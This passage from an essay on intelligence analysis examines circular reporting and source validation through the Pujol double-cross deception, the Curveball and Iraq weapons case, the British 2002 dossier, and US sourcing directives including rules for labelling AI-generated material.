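MI5 used this trust to help mislead Germany about where the Allies would land in France. The Allies invented an army group of 11 divisions, supposedly 150,000 men, waiting in Kent and Essex to cross to the Pas de Calais. Between January 1944 and D-Day, Pujol and the Germans exchanged more than 500 radio messages. His imaginary agents and MI5's other double agents supplied small pieces of information that fitted together, and the Germans worked out the false plan for themselves.

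Each of MI5's agents could report something slightly different from a different place, so they did not need to copy one another. A German analyst would have had little chance of finding a shared error like the wrong weekday in the Niger papers.

On 9 June, three days after the Normandy landings, Pujol told the Germans that he had met his agents and that the landings were a diversion before the main attack on the Pas de Calais. German commanders kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions there through July and August, and Field Marshal von Rundstedt rejected Rommel's proposal to move troops from there to Normandy. MI5 says the deception gave the Allies precious time, but it was describing its own success. Hitler had already expected an attack in the Pas de Calais, so Pujol was confirming something that his readers were inclined to believe, and his messages were only part of a larger plan.

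The flow of information from his network also discouraged the Germans, at least those in Spain, from trying to place more spies in Britain. Each apparently successful sub-agent made another source seem less necessary, although the Germans needed a new spy outside MI5's control to test the others.

### What a provenance record would have exposed

In the Niger case, a correct provenance record that went back to the papers would have exposed the common origin, and an analyst could have counted the French statement and the three CIA reports as one item. A record that stopped at the names of the services would have made the problem worse by listing a French source and another foreign one. Even a record that went back to the papers would not have shown that they were forged. Somebody had to read them and compare them with genuine ones to find that out, as the IAEA did.

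It would also have exposed the connection between Steele and the Yahoo News article, but the FBI would have had difficulty compiling it because journalists protect their sources. The FBI could have asked Steele whether he or his clients had spoken to Isikoff. If he had refused to answer or lied, the correct entry for the article's origin would have been "unknown, possibly Steele", which would have been enough to stop anyone from treating the article as independent support. The FBI already required agents to keep a file of documents supporting each factual statement in an application. That file contained the record contradicting the premise about Steele, so somebody also needed to check the statement against the file.

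Honest and careful record-keeping by the Germans would not have exposed the double-cross system. They could have noted that most of the sub-agents reached them through Pujol and treated his whole network as one source, which would have removed much of the apparent agreement with little effort. But their records would still have attributed Agent 3's letters to a Venezuelan in Glasgow and listed MI5's other double agents as separate spies with their own histories. Only information from inside MI5 could have corrected those entries. Without it, the Germans' best chance of discovering the deception was a report from a spy MI5 had never found.

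## Curveball: what failed, and whether it was circular reporting

The Germans could question Pujol, but before the invasion of Iraq no American analyst could question Curveball, the main source for the claim that Iraq was making biological weapons in lorries. The main failure was that nobody had checked the man himself, although people often call his case circular reporting and some of the evidence around him was circular.

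### One engineer and a hundred reports

In November 1999 an Iraqi chemical engineer flew to Munich on a tourist visa and asked for asylum. CBS News later gave his name as Rafid Ahmed Alwan, according to *The Record on Curveball* (Prados, 2007), a collection of official documents with a commentary. *The Curveball Saga* (Drogin and Goetz, 2005), a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that he first told German officials he had embezzled government money and would face prison at home. Then he changed his story and said he had led a team that equipped lorries to brew germs for weapons.

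The BND, Germany's foreign intelligence service, questioned Curveball from January 2000 to September 2001. It would not let American officers interview him, saying that he disliked Americans. It did send summaries to the Defense HUMINT Service, the part of the Defense Intelligence Agency that collects information from people. Defense HUMINT turned these into 95 reports for other American agencies.

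Curveball spoke Arabic and English to his questioners, and later some German. The BND summarised the interviews in German, and Defense HUMINT officers translated the summaries into English and summarised them again. This led to misunderstandings, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *CIA Was Warned About Defector's Unreliability* (2004). Robin Butler, who led the British inquiry, told Drogin and Goetz that incomplete German reporting had also misled Britain into thinking the lorries could make weapons-grade material such as anthrax spores. Curveball had spoken only of a liquid slurry, which was unsuitable for bombs or warheads.

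Defense HUMINT did not try to find out whether Curveball was telling the truth. Its officials told the WMD Commission, the presidential inquiry, that they were only a "conduit" and that a source was validated if analysts found the information credible. The Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) called this a major failure. Analysts can judge whether a story is consistent and technically possible, but collectors are responsible for testing whether a source had the access he claims, what he wants, and whether somebody else controls him.

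American confidence still grew. In December 2000 the agencies wrote that "credible reporting from a single source" suggested Iraq had produced biological agents, but that they could not confirm it. By October 2001 WINPAC, the CIA's centre for weapons analysis, judged that Iraq was continuing to produce at least three agents. In the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint judgement, the American agencies stated with high confidence that Iraq had biological weapons. By then, Curveball had supplied nothing new for a year. He claimed no knowledge of chemical weapons, but his reports influenced judgements about them too. An analyst told the inquiry that much of the confidence about chemical weapons rested on the confidence about biological ones, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a 'Curveball'* (2005).

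Curveball was the eyewitness whom Secretary of State Colin Powell described to the UN Security Council on 5 February 2003. Powell said the eyewitness had been present during production and at a 1998 accident that killed 12 technicians.

By then CIA officers had been receiving warnings for almost three years:

- In May 2000 a Defense Department specialist working at the CIA met Curveball for a medical test, to see whether he had been exposed to germs in the accident. The test was inconclusive. The specialist noticed that Curveball had a bad hangover and spoke excellent English, although the BND had said he spoke none.
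- In early 2001 the BND described him as "out of control" and could not find him.
- In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite pictures of Djerf al-Naddaf, where he said he had worked, showed a wall across the path the lorries supposedly took.
- In April 2002 another service, which Drogin and Goetz identify as Britain's MI6, told the CIA that it was inclined to believe much of his reporting but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators.

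Most of WINPAC's analysts decided that the wall was temporary, because earlier pictures showed that the Iraqis had broken and rebuilt part of it. Some suggested that Iraq had put it up to deceive satellites. A CIA memorandum for a senior policymaker similarly took years of fruitless searches by UN inspectors as a sign that the mobile laboratories were well hidden. On this reasoning, either result of the searches would have supported Curveball's account.

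Within days of Powell's speech, UN inspectors visited Djerf al-Naddaf and found a solid wall six feet high and no trace of germs. After the invasion, American investigators learned that Curveball had lost his job in 1995, the year he said the secret programme began, and travel records showed he was abroad at the time of the supposed accident. A CIA officer finally interviewed him in March 2004. In May the CIA declared his reporting fabricated, and both the CIA and Defense HUMINT recalled all of it. Curveball stood by his story until 2011, when he publicly admitted inventing it.

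### The sources said to support him

In the estimate, the agencies attributed their claim about the mobile laboratories to multiple sources. According to the WMD Commission, three people besides Curveball had reported on the laboratories, each in a single report.

The first was another asylum seeker, who reported in June 2001 that Iraq had transportable biological weapons facilities at an armaments factory. His report deserved some weight because he was a separate source making a similar claim, but nobody had evaluated his reliability. When the facility did not show up in satellite images, analysts assumed Iraq was hiding it. In October 2003 he said the factory had no equipment for producing biological weapons and he knew of none elsewhere. The WMD Commission found that Defense HUMINT had never recalled or corrected his first report.

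Another source described fermentation units on lorries and railway cars. WINPAC's lead analyst on Iraqi biological weapons relied on him when she defended Curveball to colleagues. The CIA later discovered that he was not the direct source of the information attributed to him. The public version of the inquiry's report does not identify the direct source, so outsiders cannot tell whether that person was independent of Curveball.

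The third was a former Iraqi major with links to the Iraqi National Congress (INC), an exile group led by Ahmed Chalabi that wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein. The INC brought him to the DIA in February 2002. He said that Iraq had decided in 1996 to set up mobile laboratories to evade inspectors. The DIA officer who questioned him suspected he had been coached, but the written report left this out and described him as a first-time source considered reliable. Even if true, his account gave Curveball little support, because it concerned research laboratories and did not mention production.

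In May 2002 Defense HUMINT issued a fabrication notice, a warning that the major's information was unreliable and partly invented. But it did not recall his report or attach the notice to it. An analyst who found the report in a database had to remember the notice and recognise that the report came from the same man, which was not always obvious from the text. By July analysts were using his information again, and it appeared in the October estimate and then in Powell's speech. A Defense HUMINT official who knew about the notice attended two meetings on the speech but did not realise that the passage about a defecting major concerned this source.

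Attaching the notice to the report might not have kept him out of the estimate. According to a note in the WMD Commission's report, the estimate's drafters had cited a *Vanity Fair* article in which he appeared as an unnamed defector. Recalling a secret report would not have removed this second source.

Several other things seemed to confirm the story:

UN inspectors had found handwritten Iraqi notes from the mid-1990s about mobile fermentation. The notes did not originate with Curveball and were the best support for his account, but they were evidence that Iraq had considered the idea, not that it had built anything.

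Analysts found the sites Curveball named in satellite pictures and took this as corroboration, though they saw no mobile plants there. A CIA operations officer objected at the time that a correct location might show that he had been to a place, but not that he knew of any weapons work in it.

A CIA memorandum of December 2002 claimed that American contractors had confirmed or replicated the design of Curveball's mobile laboratory, and added "it works". *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* (Leitenberg, 2006) concluded that the contractors had apparently only drawn pictures, and had drawn them to specifications from the CIA and its contractor. If so, the CIA was counting its own idea of a mobile laboratory as confirmation of Curveball's. Drogin and Goetz report instead that CIA artists worked from Curveball's sketches, and that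 an independent laboratory helped to evaluate the data. Even a successful test would have shown only that somebody could build such a laboratory.

At a conference in 2001, American officers and three allied services judged Curveball's core reporting reliable. All four were assessing the statements of one man, whom only the BND was questioning, so their agreement did not independently confirm what he said.

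### Agreement with the inspectors

Analysts also trusted Curveball because his story matched what they already suspected. A UN inspector had speculated in 1992 that Iraq might be making germs in vehicles, and inspectors later searched lorry parks and stopped ice-cream vans. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had made biological weapons before the 1991 war but denied having mobile plants. Curveball said Iraq had planned the mobile programme in May 1995. WINPAC's analysts found this timing logical, because Iraq could safely admit to its old factories once it had a plan to replace them with lorries.

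The match between Curveball's account and the inspectors' suspicions is weak evidence if an informed liar would have produced it about as often as an honest witness, because the likelihood ratio is then close to 1. In an argument at the CIA in December 2002, the WINPAC analyst said she had confirmed many of Curveball's details on the internet. According to a participant, an operations officer replied that Curveball had got them there. CIA officials later concluded that he had mixed facts with internet research and office gossip. Nobody has shown exactly what he read, but an asylum seeker who wanted to interest a Western intelligence service had good reason to tell it something it already feared.

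A better test would have used details that he could not have looked up and that analysts could check, such as the wall at Djerf al-Naddaf. Satellite pictures showed the wall in place by May 1997, and he claimed to have helped assemble a germ unit there that July. Yet he left the wall out in 2001, when he built a model of the site for the BND and drew detailed sketches.

*Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006), a Military.com article, proposes a more direct route. It says that the UN inspector Scott Ritter told Chalabi in 1998 that Iraq might have mobile laboratories, and that the idea then reached German intelligence through Curveball, whose brother worked for Chalabi. This would be circular reporting, with an inspector's guess coming back as an eyewitness account. But evidence that the idea passed from Chalabi to Curveball is missing. The WMD Commission reported that the CIA's post-war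 investigations found no connection between Curveball's reporting and the INC, and a BND official told Drogin and Goetz that Curveball had little contact with his brother, a former bodyguard of Chalabi's.

### Who warned whom

The people involved disagree about how much the CIA's leaders knew before Powell spoke.

BND officials told Drogin and Goetz that they had always described the information as unproven. They said Curveball never claimed to have seen anyone produce germs, and that he had only heard rumours of the accident. The WMD Commission, working from American reports, wrote that he claimed to have been present at it. After so many translations, it is hard to say where the difference arose. The BND was less frank in its official dealings. In December 2002 it again refused the CIA access to Curveball but agreed that the Americans could use his information publicly, provided they protected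 the source.

Tyler Drumheller, who ran the CIA's operations in Europe, said he had lunch with the BND's representative in Washington in late September or early October 2002. By his account, the German told him that Curveball had suffered a breakdown and was probably a fabricator, and warned that the BND would deny this if asked. Drumheller said he passed this on to his superiors, his staff and WINPAC, but thought it "no big deal" because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence. Prados summarises a milder version from the memoirs of George Tenet, the former CIA director. Asked about the lunch years later, the representative denied using the word "fabricator" and said he had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify.

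On 19 December an assistant to John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, called a meeting to settle the matter. Margaret Henoch, who worked for Drumheller, argued that the CIA should not rely on Curveball. She pointed out that his reporting had improved suspiciously over time and declined once he had permission to stay in Germany. The WINPAC analyst defended Curveball, and the assistant deferred to the analyst as the expert on the case. In his written summary, the assistant described Curveball as credible, though he mentioned further down that the BND might be lowering its opinion of Curveball.

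Drumheller said he warned McLaughlin in person shortly before the speech, and that McLaughlin answered, "Oh my! I hope that's not true." He also said he mentioned the problem to Tenet by telephone the night before Powell spoke. Tenet agreed that they had talked, but said it was only about a telephone number. In a statement of 1 April 2005, McLaughlin wrote that he had "absolutely no recall" of the meeting with Drumheller, which was not on his calendar. He remembered analysts assuring him that the reporting was good.

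Henoch and James Pavitt, the head of CIA operations, both remembered Drumheller telling them that he had raised the matter with McLaughlin. Their accounts make it less likely that he invented the meeting after the war, but cannot confirm that it took place, because both rely on what he told them. Another officer gave separate evidence that Drumheller had doubts at the time. This officer remembered Drumheller coming to him before the speech with worries about Curveball, and said he had emailed them to one of McLaughlin's aides. The aide did not recall receiving the email.

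McLaughlin's best argument is that if a BND officer really called Curveball a fabricator before the estimate came out, somebody should have issued a formal notice at once and withdrawn some or all of the reports, but nobody did. The surviving written warnings are also milder than the conversations people remember. On 3 February 2003 Drumheller's office emailed McLaughlin's assistant that the BND could not vouch for the information, but the passages that the WMD Commission quotes do not call Curveball a liar. The Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts in some form, but it was less sure that he had heard them in full, and it found no evidence that CIA leaders had passed them to Powell.

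The dispute matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame, but less for judging the evidence. Even in Tenet's mild account of the lunch, Curveball was a single source whom nobody could verify, and that was incompatible with high confidence.

### Circular reporting or failed validation

The *Vanity Fair* article fits the definition of circular reporting, because a source the DIA had already rejected reappeared in what seemed to be new evidence. The conference of four services comes close to fitting it, and so do the contractors' drawings if Leitenberg is right.

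The two governments also drew confidence in Curveball from each other. American officials repeatedly told the BND that three or four sources supported him. McLaughlin took the BND's permission to quote Curveball as a sign that it trusted Curveball. A BND supervisor who watched Powell's speech thought that the Americans must have a lot of other evidence. After the invasion, troops found two trailers full of equipment. The CIA showed Curveball photographs, and he recognised parts like those he had described. The CIA and DIA then announced that the trailers were mobile germ factories. The trailers were supposed to confirm Curveball's story, but he had helped to identify them. Investigators later concluded that they almost certainly made hydrogen.

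The number of reports probably misled people too. McLaughlin listed "close to a hundred reports" among his reasons for confidence. If a reader treated each of 95 reports as independent and gave it a likelihood ratio of only 1.1, which is almost no evidence, together they would multiply the odds by more than 8,500 and turn a 10% chance into 99.9%. But if one man is inventing everything, he can easily keep producing reports, so their number is little evidence that they are true.

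Yet WINPAC's analysts knew that Curveball supplied nearly all the detail, and they had not mistaken one source for four. They believed him because his account was technical, consistent and in line with their expectations. McLaughlin's assistant knew that without Curveball the assessment would have one other human source and "not much more". WINPAC's analysts would probably have reached the same conclusion even without the circular items in the file.

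The people who miscounted the sources were further from the file. The estimate's readers saw "multiple sources", and even Drumheller and Pavitt, two of the most senior officers in CIA operations, said they had not realised how much depended on one man. The false support may have misled Powell most. According to a State Department official who worked on the speech, Powell wanted to use only corroborated information, although some CIA staff were not aware of such a rule. On paper, the claim about mobile laboratories met that standard because it had four sources.

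So the main failure was not validating the source properly, and circular or worthless support helped to hide it. The WMD Commission put most of the blame on the analysts' earlier assumptions about Iraq, which made one unchecked source seem sufficient. Both explanations can be true, since people seldom work hard to check a story they expect to be true.

The two diagnoses call for different work. To prevent the miscounting, someone would have had to list the original sources behind the claim and what each had said. The list would have shown one man whom only the BND could question, an unevaluated asylum seeker, a source with uncertain access and a known fabricator who had talked about research. Analysts could have compiled most of it from their own files, but the CIA learned only later that one of the sources was passing on somebody else's information.

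Validating Curveball required access to him, which was much harder to get. When the head of the BND finally agreed to the interview, several of his senior officers threatened to resign. The CIA's interviewer, who spoke fluent German, took about a week to conclude that Curveball was lying. He had the results of the post-war investigation, but the satellite pictures of the wall had been available since 2001. If the BND had still refused, the CIA could have told its readers plainly that nobody on the American side had been able to check him.

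### What an honest grade would have been

The Admiralty Code can express that. The grades below apply the 2003 definitions to what American officials knew about Curveball at each stage, or could have known from their own files.

| Date | What they knew | Grade for the claim of mobile production |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2000 | An untested asylum seeker had told a plausible story that fitted Iraq's past behaviour | F3 |
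| End of 2001 | He had supplied about a hundred reports, none of which confirmed his access, and pictures conflicted with his account of Djerf al-Naddaf | F3, with a 5 for his description of the site |
| October 2002 | One service saw signs of a fabricator, and the BND could not verify his information | F3, with the warnings in the text |
| Mid-February 2003 | UN inspectors had found the wall solid and no sign of weapons work | D4 |
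| May 2004 | He had lied about his job and his whereabouts | E5 |

The D for February 2003 is debatable, because inspectors had disproved only part of Curveball's story. The F for the end of 2001 doesn't strictly fit, because F is only for new sources, but the code has no letter for a source who has reported for nearly two years without anyone checking him. An evaluator who applied the definitions exactly might have raised him to C just because he had kept reporting.

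The F in an honest F3 grade would have prevented some of the misleading language about Curveball. In the estimate, the agencies described him as an Iraqi defector whom they deemed "credible". They apparently meant that his information was technically plausible, but an ordinary reader would think they meant that he was trustworthy. Requiring a reliability letter would also have forced somebody to take responsibility for choosing it. Defense HUMINT left validation to the analysts, who could judge only the story. Henoch says that when she raised her doubts about the man with Pavitt, he told her that this too was for the analysts to decide.

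But the grade might not have been honest. WINPAC's analysts thought that other sources confirmed Curveball's information, so they might well have given it a 1 and then chosen a letter to match, as the evaluators did in the Army's 1968 exercise. The DIA, for example, reported that the INC major was reliable even though the officer who had questioned him suspected coaching. Grading the supporting sources might have made more difference to Powell's speech. A careful reader who saw an E beside the major and an F beside the asylum seeker would have seen that the corroboration was weak, but the E would have had to reach every copy of the major's report.

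It is much less likely that better grades would have prevented the war. The day before the speech, the specialist who had met Curveball in 2000 wrote to a superior that the CIA should look into Curveball's reliability before using his story. The superior replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said". He later said he had no inside knowledge and was going by the newspapers.

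## Keeping reports apart from assessments, and withdrawing them

Evaluators grade reports, but senior readers such as Powell mostly see assessments, which omit the grades and may blend a source's statements with analysts' conclusions. Services try to prevent this blending by having writers mark which sentences give a source's information and which give their own thinking. If a report later proves false, the service that issued it should withdraw it. Withdrawal is much easier when writers have marked their sentences this way, because readers can see which parts of an assessment the report supported.

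### From the comment field to the finished assessment

The separation begins in the raw report, where the main text gives only what the source said and anything else goes into a comment. In American reports from human sources, a "source comment" gives the source's own opinion and a "field comment" gives the collector's. In the port case, the reporting officer wrote that forty crates of rocket parts had arrived, and left out the clerk's "I think". A comment could have conveyed the clerk's doubt without identifying anyone: "Source was repeating a second person, who had not opened a crate."

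Anyone who copies the comment has to copy its label too. Suppose the officer adds a guess that the crates were meant for the army's coastal batteries. If another office copies the guess into a summary without the label, readers will think the clerk reported it.

NATO expects the finished assessment to distinguish facts, gaps in knowledge and the analyst's own view. Powell similarly required his intelligence officers to tell him what they knew, what they didn't know and what they thought, and always to make clear which was which. One of NATO's review methods, the key assumptions check, breaks an assessment into its underlying assumptions and tests each with a series of questions. If too many are unsupported, the assessment may be wrong.

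American agencies follow two directives from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Congress set up after the attacks of September 2001 and the intelligence failure over Iraq. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), known as ICD 203, contains nine standards for analytic writing. Under one of them, analysts should distinguish underlying information from assumptions and judgements. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument. A judgement is a conclusion based on the information, the analysis and the assumptions. Analysts should state an assumption if the argument depends on it or if it fills an important gap, and explain how the judgement would be affected if the assumption proved wrong.

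ICD 203's rule applies to the wall across Curveball's supposed lorry route, which most of the CIA's weapons analysts took to be temporary. They should have written something like, "We assume that the wall is temporary. If it is permanent, the lorries could not have used this route, and the source's account of the site is false." Readers would then have known to ask the UN inspectors to check the wall.

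ODNI also fixes the meaning of probability words. Its "likely" means 55 to 80 per cent, while NATO's means 60 to 90, so an American analyst and a NATO analyst who both give an event an 85 per cent chance should use different words. ODNI bars analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers confuse how strong the basis for a judgement is with how likely the event is.

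The other directive, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* (ICD 206, 2015), covers the links from an assessment back to its sources. It has three main devices.

| Device | What the analyst provides | In the port case |
|---|---|---|
| Source reference citation | A numbered endnote that identifies the document, its issuer and its date | The number and date of the report on the clerk's remark |
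| Source descriptor | A short account of what affects one source's quality, such as access, motive or expertise | "A source with a good record who was repeating a second person" |
| Source summary statement | A view of all the sources together, including which matter most and which corroborate or conflict | "One human source describes the crates. A satellite picture supports a delivery but not its contents." |

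An analyst must add a citation wherever a judgement, an estimate or a level of confidence depends on a source, and should cite the most original source suitable for analysis. This makes circular reporting easier to spot, since four summaries of the clerk's report should all lead to one endnote. But analysts can cite only sources they can see. In the Niger case, a CIA analyst in 2002 could have cited the foreign service's reports but not the forged papers behind them.

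The descriptor has a similar limit. For intelligence sources, analysts must take it from the source document and explain any substantial change. This rule stops analysts from improving a source's reputation, but it also preserves the collector's omissions. A faithful descriptor of the former Iraqi major would not have mentioned the suspected coaching, because the DIA's report did not mention it.

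The source summary statement would have helped Powell most, because he could have read in one sentence that nearly everything about the mobile laboratories came from a man no American analyst had interviewed. It is also the only one of the three that ODNI does not require, though ODNI strongly encourages it.

### One paragraph, taken apart

The following invented paragraph about the port reads smoothly and mixes everything up:

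> Rocket components arrived at the port on Tuesday night in about forty crates and left by lorry. The army is clearly re-equipping its coastal batteries, which could be operational within weeks.

An analyst who followed the two directives might write this instead:

> A source with a good record reported that about forty crates reached the port on Tuesday night. The source was repeating a second person, who thought the crates held rocket parts but had not opened one. A satellite picture shows more lorries than usual at the port. We assume that the lorries came to collect the crates. If they came for other cargo, only the source's report supports the delivery. It is likely that a large delivery reached the port. There is a roughly even chance that it included rocket parts. We do not know where the lorries went, and we have no reporting on the coastal batteries.

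The new version is about three times as long, which is a burden for a reader with forty such items to get through. But it leaves out the claim about the coastal batteries. No source had mentioned them, and the word "clearly" had made that easy to miss. If the clerk turns out to be a fabricator, a reader can strike out the first two sentences and see that only a picture of some lorries remains, whereas nobody could tell which words to remove from the original.

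The line between information and judgement is not always sharp. Someone had to decide that the shapes in the satellite picture were lorries, and someone had to know how many lorries are usual. Analysts can't examine every judgement behind an observation, so it seems reasonable to treat the observation as information until someone has grounds to dispute it.

### The rules in 2026, and text written by AI

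Both directives date from January 2015 and replaced versions from 2007. ODNI approved ICD 203 again in June 2023, and the directive's latest amendment requires agencies to train analysts in the standards every year. Both still appear to be in force, because the last published version of the official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, includes them, though with a notice that the agencies' policies are under review.

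ODNI's newer directive *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), or ICD 505, deals with material that AI has produced. An agency must tell recipients, for example with a watermark, when one of its AI systems has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive. It may omit the notice to protect operations, sources or security. It must also keep data traceable from an AI system's inputs to its outputs as far as practicable, and design relevant systems so that staff can follow ICD 203 and ICD 206. Staff remain responsible for the analysis. Most of the directive does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else.

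A separate standard from December 2024 partly fills that gap. According to Federal News Network, it sets out how intelligence officers should cite AI-generated reporting and generative AI systems, along with other open and commercial sources.

A watermark shows that an AI system helped produce the text, but not which sentences restate a report and which ones the system inferred. An analyst still has to compare the text with its sources to tell them apart.

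### Layering

An analyst who builds on another's judgement can drop its uncertainties, even when they were carefully marked. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) calls this mistake "layering". It says that in "a few significant instances" analysts built assessments on earlier judgements "without carrying forward the uncertainties of the underlying judgments" (quoted on OnTheIssues, a website about politicians' positions).

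The committee's main example was the agencies' assessment, in the estimate of October 2002, that Iraq had begun to produce mustard gas and nerve agents again. This depended largely on a second assessment, that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons around in the spring of 2002, which depended in turn on a third, that the presence of a certain type of tanker lorry was a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. Readers of the first assessment did not see the words "might" and "possible" in the other two. The WMD Commission later found a further weakness in the third assessment. Analysts thought they were seeing more activity at suspect sites, partly because satellites were photographing those sites more often.

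Layering can make an unlikely conclusion look likely, even if nobody exaggerates. Suppose each of three judgements has a 70% chance of being right if the one below it is right. The chance that all three are right is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 34%. ODNI's scale calls 70% "likely" and 34% "unlikely", but an analyst who takes the two lower judgements as established will still write "likely" at the top. The conclusion might be true for some other reason, but then the analyst should have evidence of that reason.

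ICD 206 makes layering harder, because an analyst who has to cite the most original source would cite the pictures of tanker lorries instead of last year's assessment. Without such citations, it takes a long time to trace a conclusion to its evidence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence spent a year doing so. Its staff began with about 15,000 pages of assessments and reports, then made almost 100 further requests and received over 30,000 pages in reply. *Iraq Intelligence Failures* (Kerr, 2004) reports that the committee found the estimate's judgements that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme were either overstated or unsupported by the underlying reports.

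### The British dossier of September 2002

Doubts can also disappear in a single step, when officials rewrite a secret assessment for the public. On 24 September 2002 the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons that drew on assessments by the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), the senior officials who agree Britain's intelligence judgements. In March the JIC had described the intelligence on Iraq's weapons programmes as "sporadic and patchy", and on 9 September it had warned that intelligence remained limited and that much of its paper was necessarily based on judgement. In his foreword, the prime minister, Tony Blair, wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Iraq was still producing chemical and biological weapons.

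The Butler Review compared the dossier with the secret assessments and concluded that the dossier's judgements went to the outer limits of the available intelligence but not beyond them. The "serious weakness" was that the dossier did not make the JIC's warnings about the limits of that intelligence clear enough, so readers could think the evidence was fuller and firmer than it was. The JIC's name on the document made this worse, because the public took the dossier for the committee's dispassionate view, while ministers wanted something they could use to argue for their policy.

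The best-known example is the claim that Iraqi forces could use chemical or biological weapons within 45 minutes of an order. Intelligence officials believed that the original report referred to battlefield munitions, but the dossier did not explain this, and some newspapers reported that Iraqi missiles could hit British bases in Cyprus within that time. The Butler Review found that the JIC should not have included the claim in its own assessment or in the dossier without stating what it was thought to refer to. The JIC's secret assessment had also left out this uncertainty, so in this case the omission in the dossier came from the assessment.

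The Americans had the same problem in the same weeks. *Report Says CIA Distorted Iraq Data* (Priest, 2004) describes how the CIA's public white paper of October 2002 exaggerated the evidence that Congress had received in secret a few days earlier. The drafters had removed phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess" from many sentences, which turned opinions into statements of fact. The secret estimate had a milder form of this fault. PBS's *intelligence failures background report* quotes John McLaughlin admitting that the short summary at the front had too few caveats, although the full text, which some readers apparently never opened, spelled out the doubts and disagreements.

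A drafter can keep "we judge" in a public paper without endangering anybody, but citations could expose sources. Under ICD 206, agencies therefore remove all sourcing information before they publish an assessment, so the public has only the wording to go by.

The 2016 report of Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the Iraq war urged analysts to separate facts and knowledge scrupulously from opinion, judgement or belief. It also warned them against "unwittingly crossing the line from supposition to certainty", which it said they could do by constantly repeating received wisdom.

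### What a recall notice has to reach

If a report itself is wrong, for example because the source fabricated it, the service can withdraw it and tell readers so in a **recall notice**. In the port case, the service would send one if the clerk admitted that he made up the crates for money.

The service first has to put a warning on every stored copy of the clerk's report. (Defense HUMINT skipped this step with the former Iraqi major, and analysts kept using his reports.) Then the naval headquarters, the embassy, the customs liaison office and the allied service, which all repeated the report, must each find their own summary and warn their own readers. If the clerk's report was used to confirm another report, an evaluator must also review that other report's credibility grade, because a grade of 1 that depended on the clerk is no longer valid.

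The notice then has to reach the assessments that used the clerk's report. If analysts cited the report by its number, the service can search for that number to find each assessment, and even the sentence that cites the report. It then has to repeat the search for later papers that cited those assessments. In a technical specification for machine-readable citations, ODNI explains that they make information easier to trace and also let collectors analyse how often their reports are used.

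When a report is withdrawn, the analyst reassesses each judgement that depended on it using the remaining evidence, rather than automatically deleting the judgement. In the earlier example of two independent reports, losing one lowers the probability from 64% to 31%, and the claim may still deserve a mention. This assumes that the withdrawn report carries no information, as when a man invents stories for money. If a hostile service planted the report, the analyst has learned what that service wanted people to believe, and the probability may have to fall below its starting value. A German officer who discovered in June 1944 that MI5 controlled Pujol should have concluded that the Pas de Calais was an unlikely place for the main landing.

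Copies of a withdrawn report, and conclusions based on it, often stay in use after the withdrawal notice goes out. A search for the report's number will not find printouts, or summaries that left the number out. People who read an assessment months ago may remember its conclusion but not what it depended on, and may see no reason to open a notice about a report they never read.

Citations also record only the dependence that an analyst noticed and wrote down. A search for Curveball's reports might have found every sentence on biological weapons but missed the ones on chemical weapons, which he had influenced only indirectly.

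The record-keeping has gaps too. ODNI applies its sourcing rules only to listed types of product, and agencies can ask for exemptions. An agency that cites a fleeting source, such as a telephone call or a chat session, generally has to keep a record of it for only one year. For estimates with a set period of validity, the minimum is that period or five years, whichever is shorter. The CIA recalled Curveball's reporting more than two and a half years after his last interview with the BND, by which time an agency on a one-year schedule could have discarded its notes of a call about him.

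### The British withdrawal of 2003

MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service, issued two reports about Iraqi production of chemical and biological agents on 11 and 23 September 2002, while officials were finishing the dossier. Both came from a new source. According to the Butler Review, they gave the dossier's drafters significant assurance that Iraq was producing these agents at the time.

Specialists in the Defence Intelligence Staff, who knew the most about such weapons, thought the dossier's language was too certain. MI6 considered the new reporting too sensitive to show them, but their managers knew about it and accepted the stronger wording. According to the Butler Review, the managers should have arranged for the specialists to see the report instead of judging its significance themselves. Any system of citations has this weakness, since specialists cannot check a source that only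 a few senior people may read.

Some people inside MI6 soon doubted the source, who had described chemical agents in glass containers. One pointed out that munitions do not normally use glass and that a popular film, *The Rock*, had shown nerve agent in glass spheres. Chilcot's inquiry found that by February 2003, a month before the invasion, MI6 had concluded that the source had been lying but did not tell the prime minister's office.

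MI6 withdrew the reports in July 2003. After the war it had interviewed the man who was supposed to have supplied the information, and he denied having done so.

By then the dossier had been public for ten months, and its readers could not tell which sentences the reports had strengthened. Blair's office said in 2004 that he had learned of the withdrawal only through the Butler Review, which made it public a year after it happened. In October 2004 the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, told Parliament that MI6 had withdrawn more of its Iraq reporting, including the report behind the 45-minute claim.

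MI6 eventually withdrew the reports, so the procedure worked in a narrow sense. But a notice sent to the recipients of a report doesn't reach people who know only the conclusion drawn from it. In this case, those people included the public, Parliament and apparently the prime minister. A correction would have had to be distributed as widely as the dossier was. The delay before July is harder to excuse. MI6 could have sent an interim warning in February that it no longer trusted the source, without waiting to interview anyone in Iraq.

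Agencies can withdraw assessments as well as reports, but the grounds for withdrawing an assessment are harder to check. In early 2026 the CIA announced that it would retract or revise 19 of its intelligence reports to remove bias. The Contrarian's *When Intelligence Judgments Become the Problem* argues that the decision may teach analysts which conclusions are acceptable. It also notes that several former officials questioned the basis for the decision after reading the three reports that the CIA had posted in redacted form. When a source turns out to have lied, the service can state what he said and why it was false. An outsider assessing a charge of bias needs to see the information and the reasoning separately to judge whether the analyst or the critic is being unfair.

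### Whether the standards work

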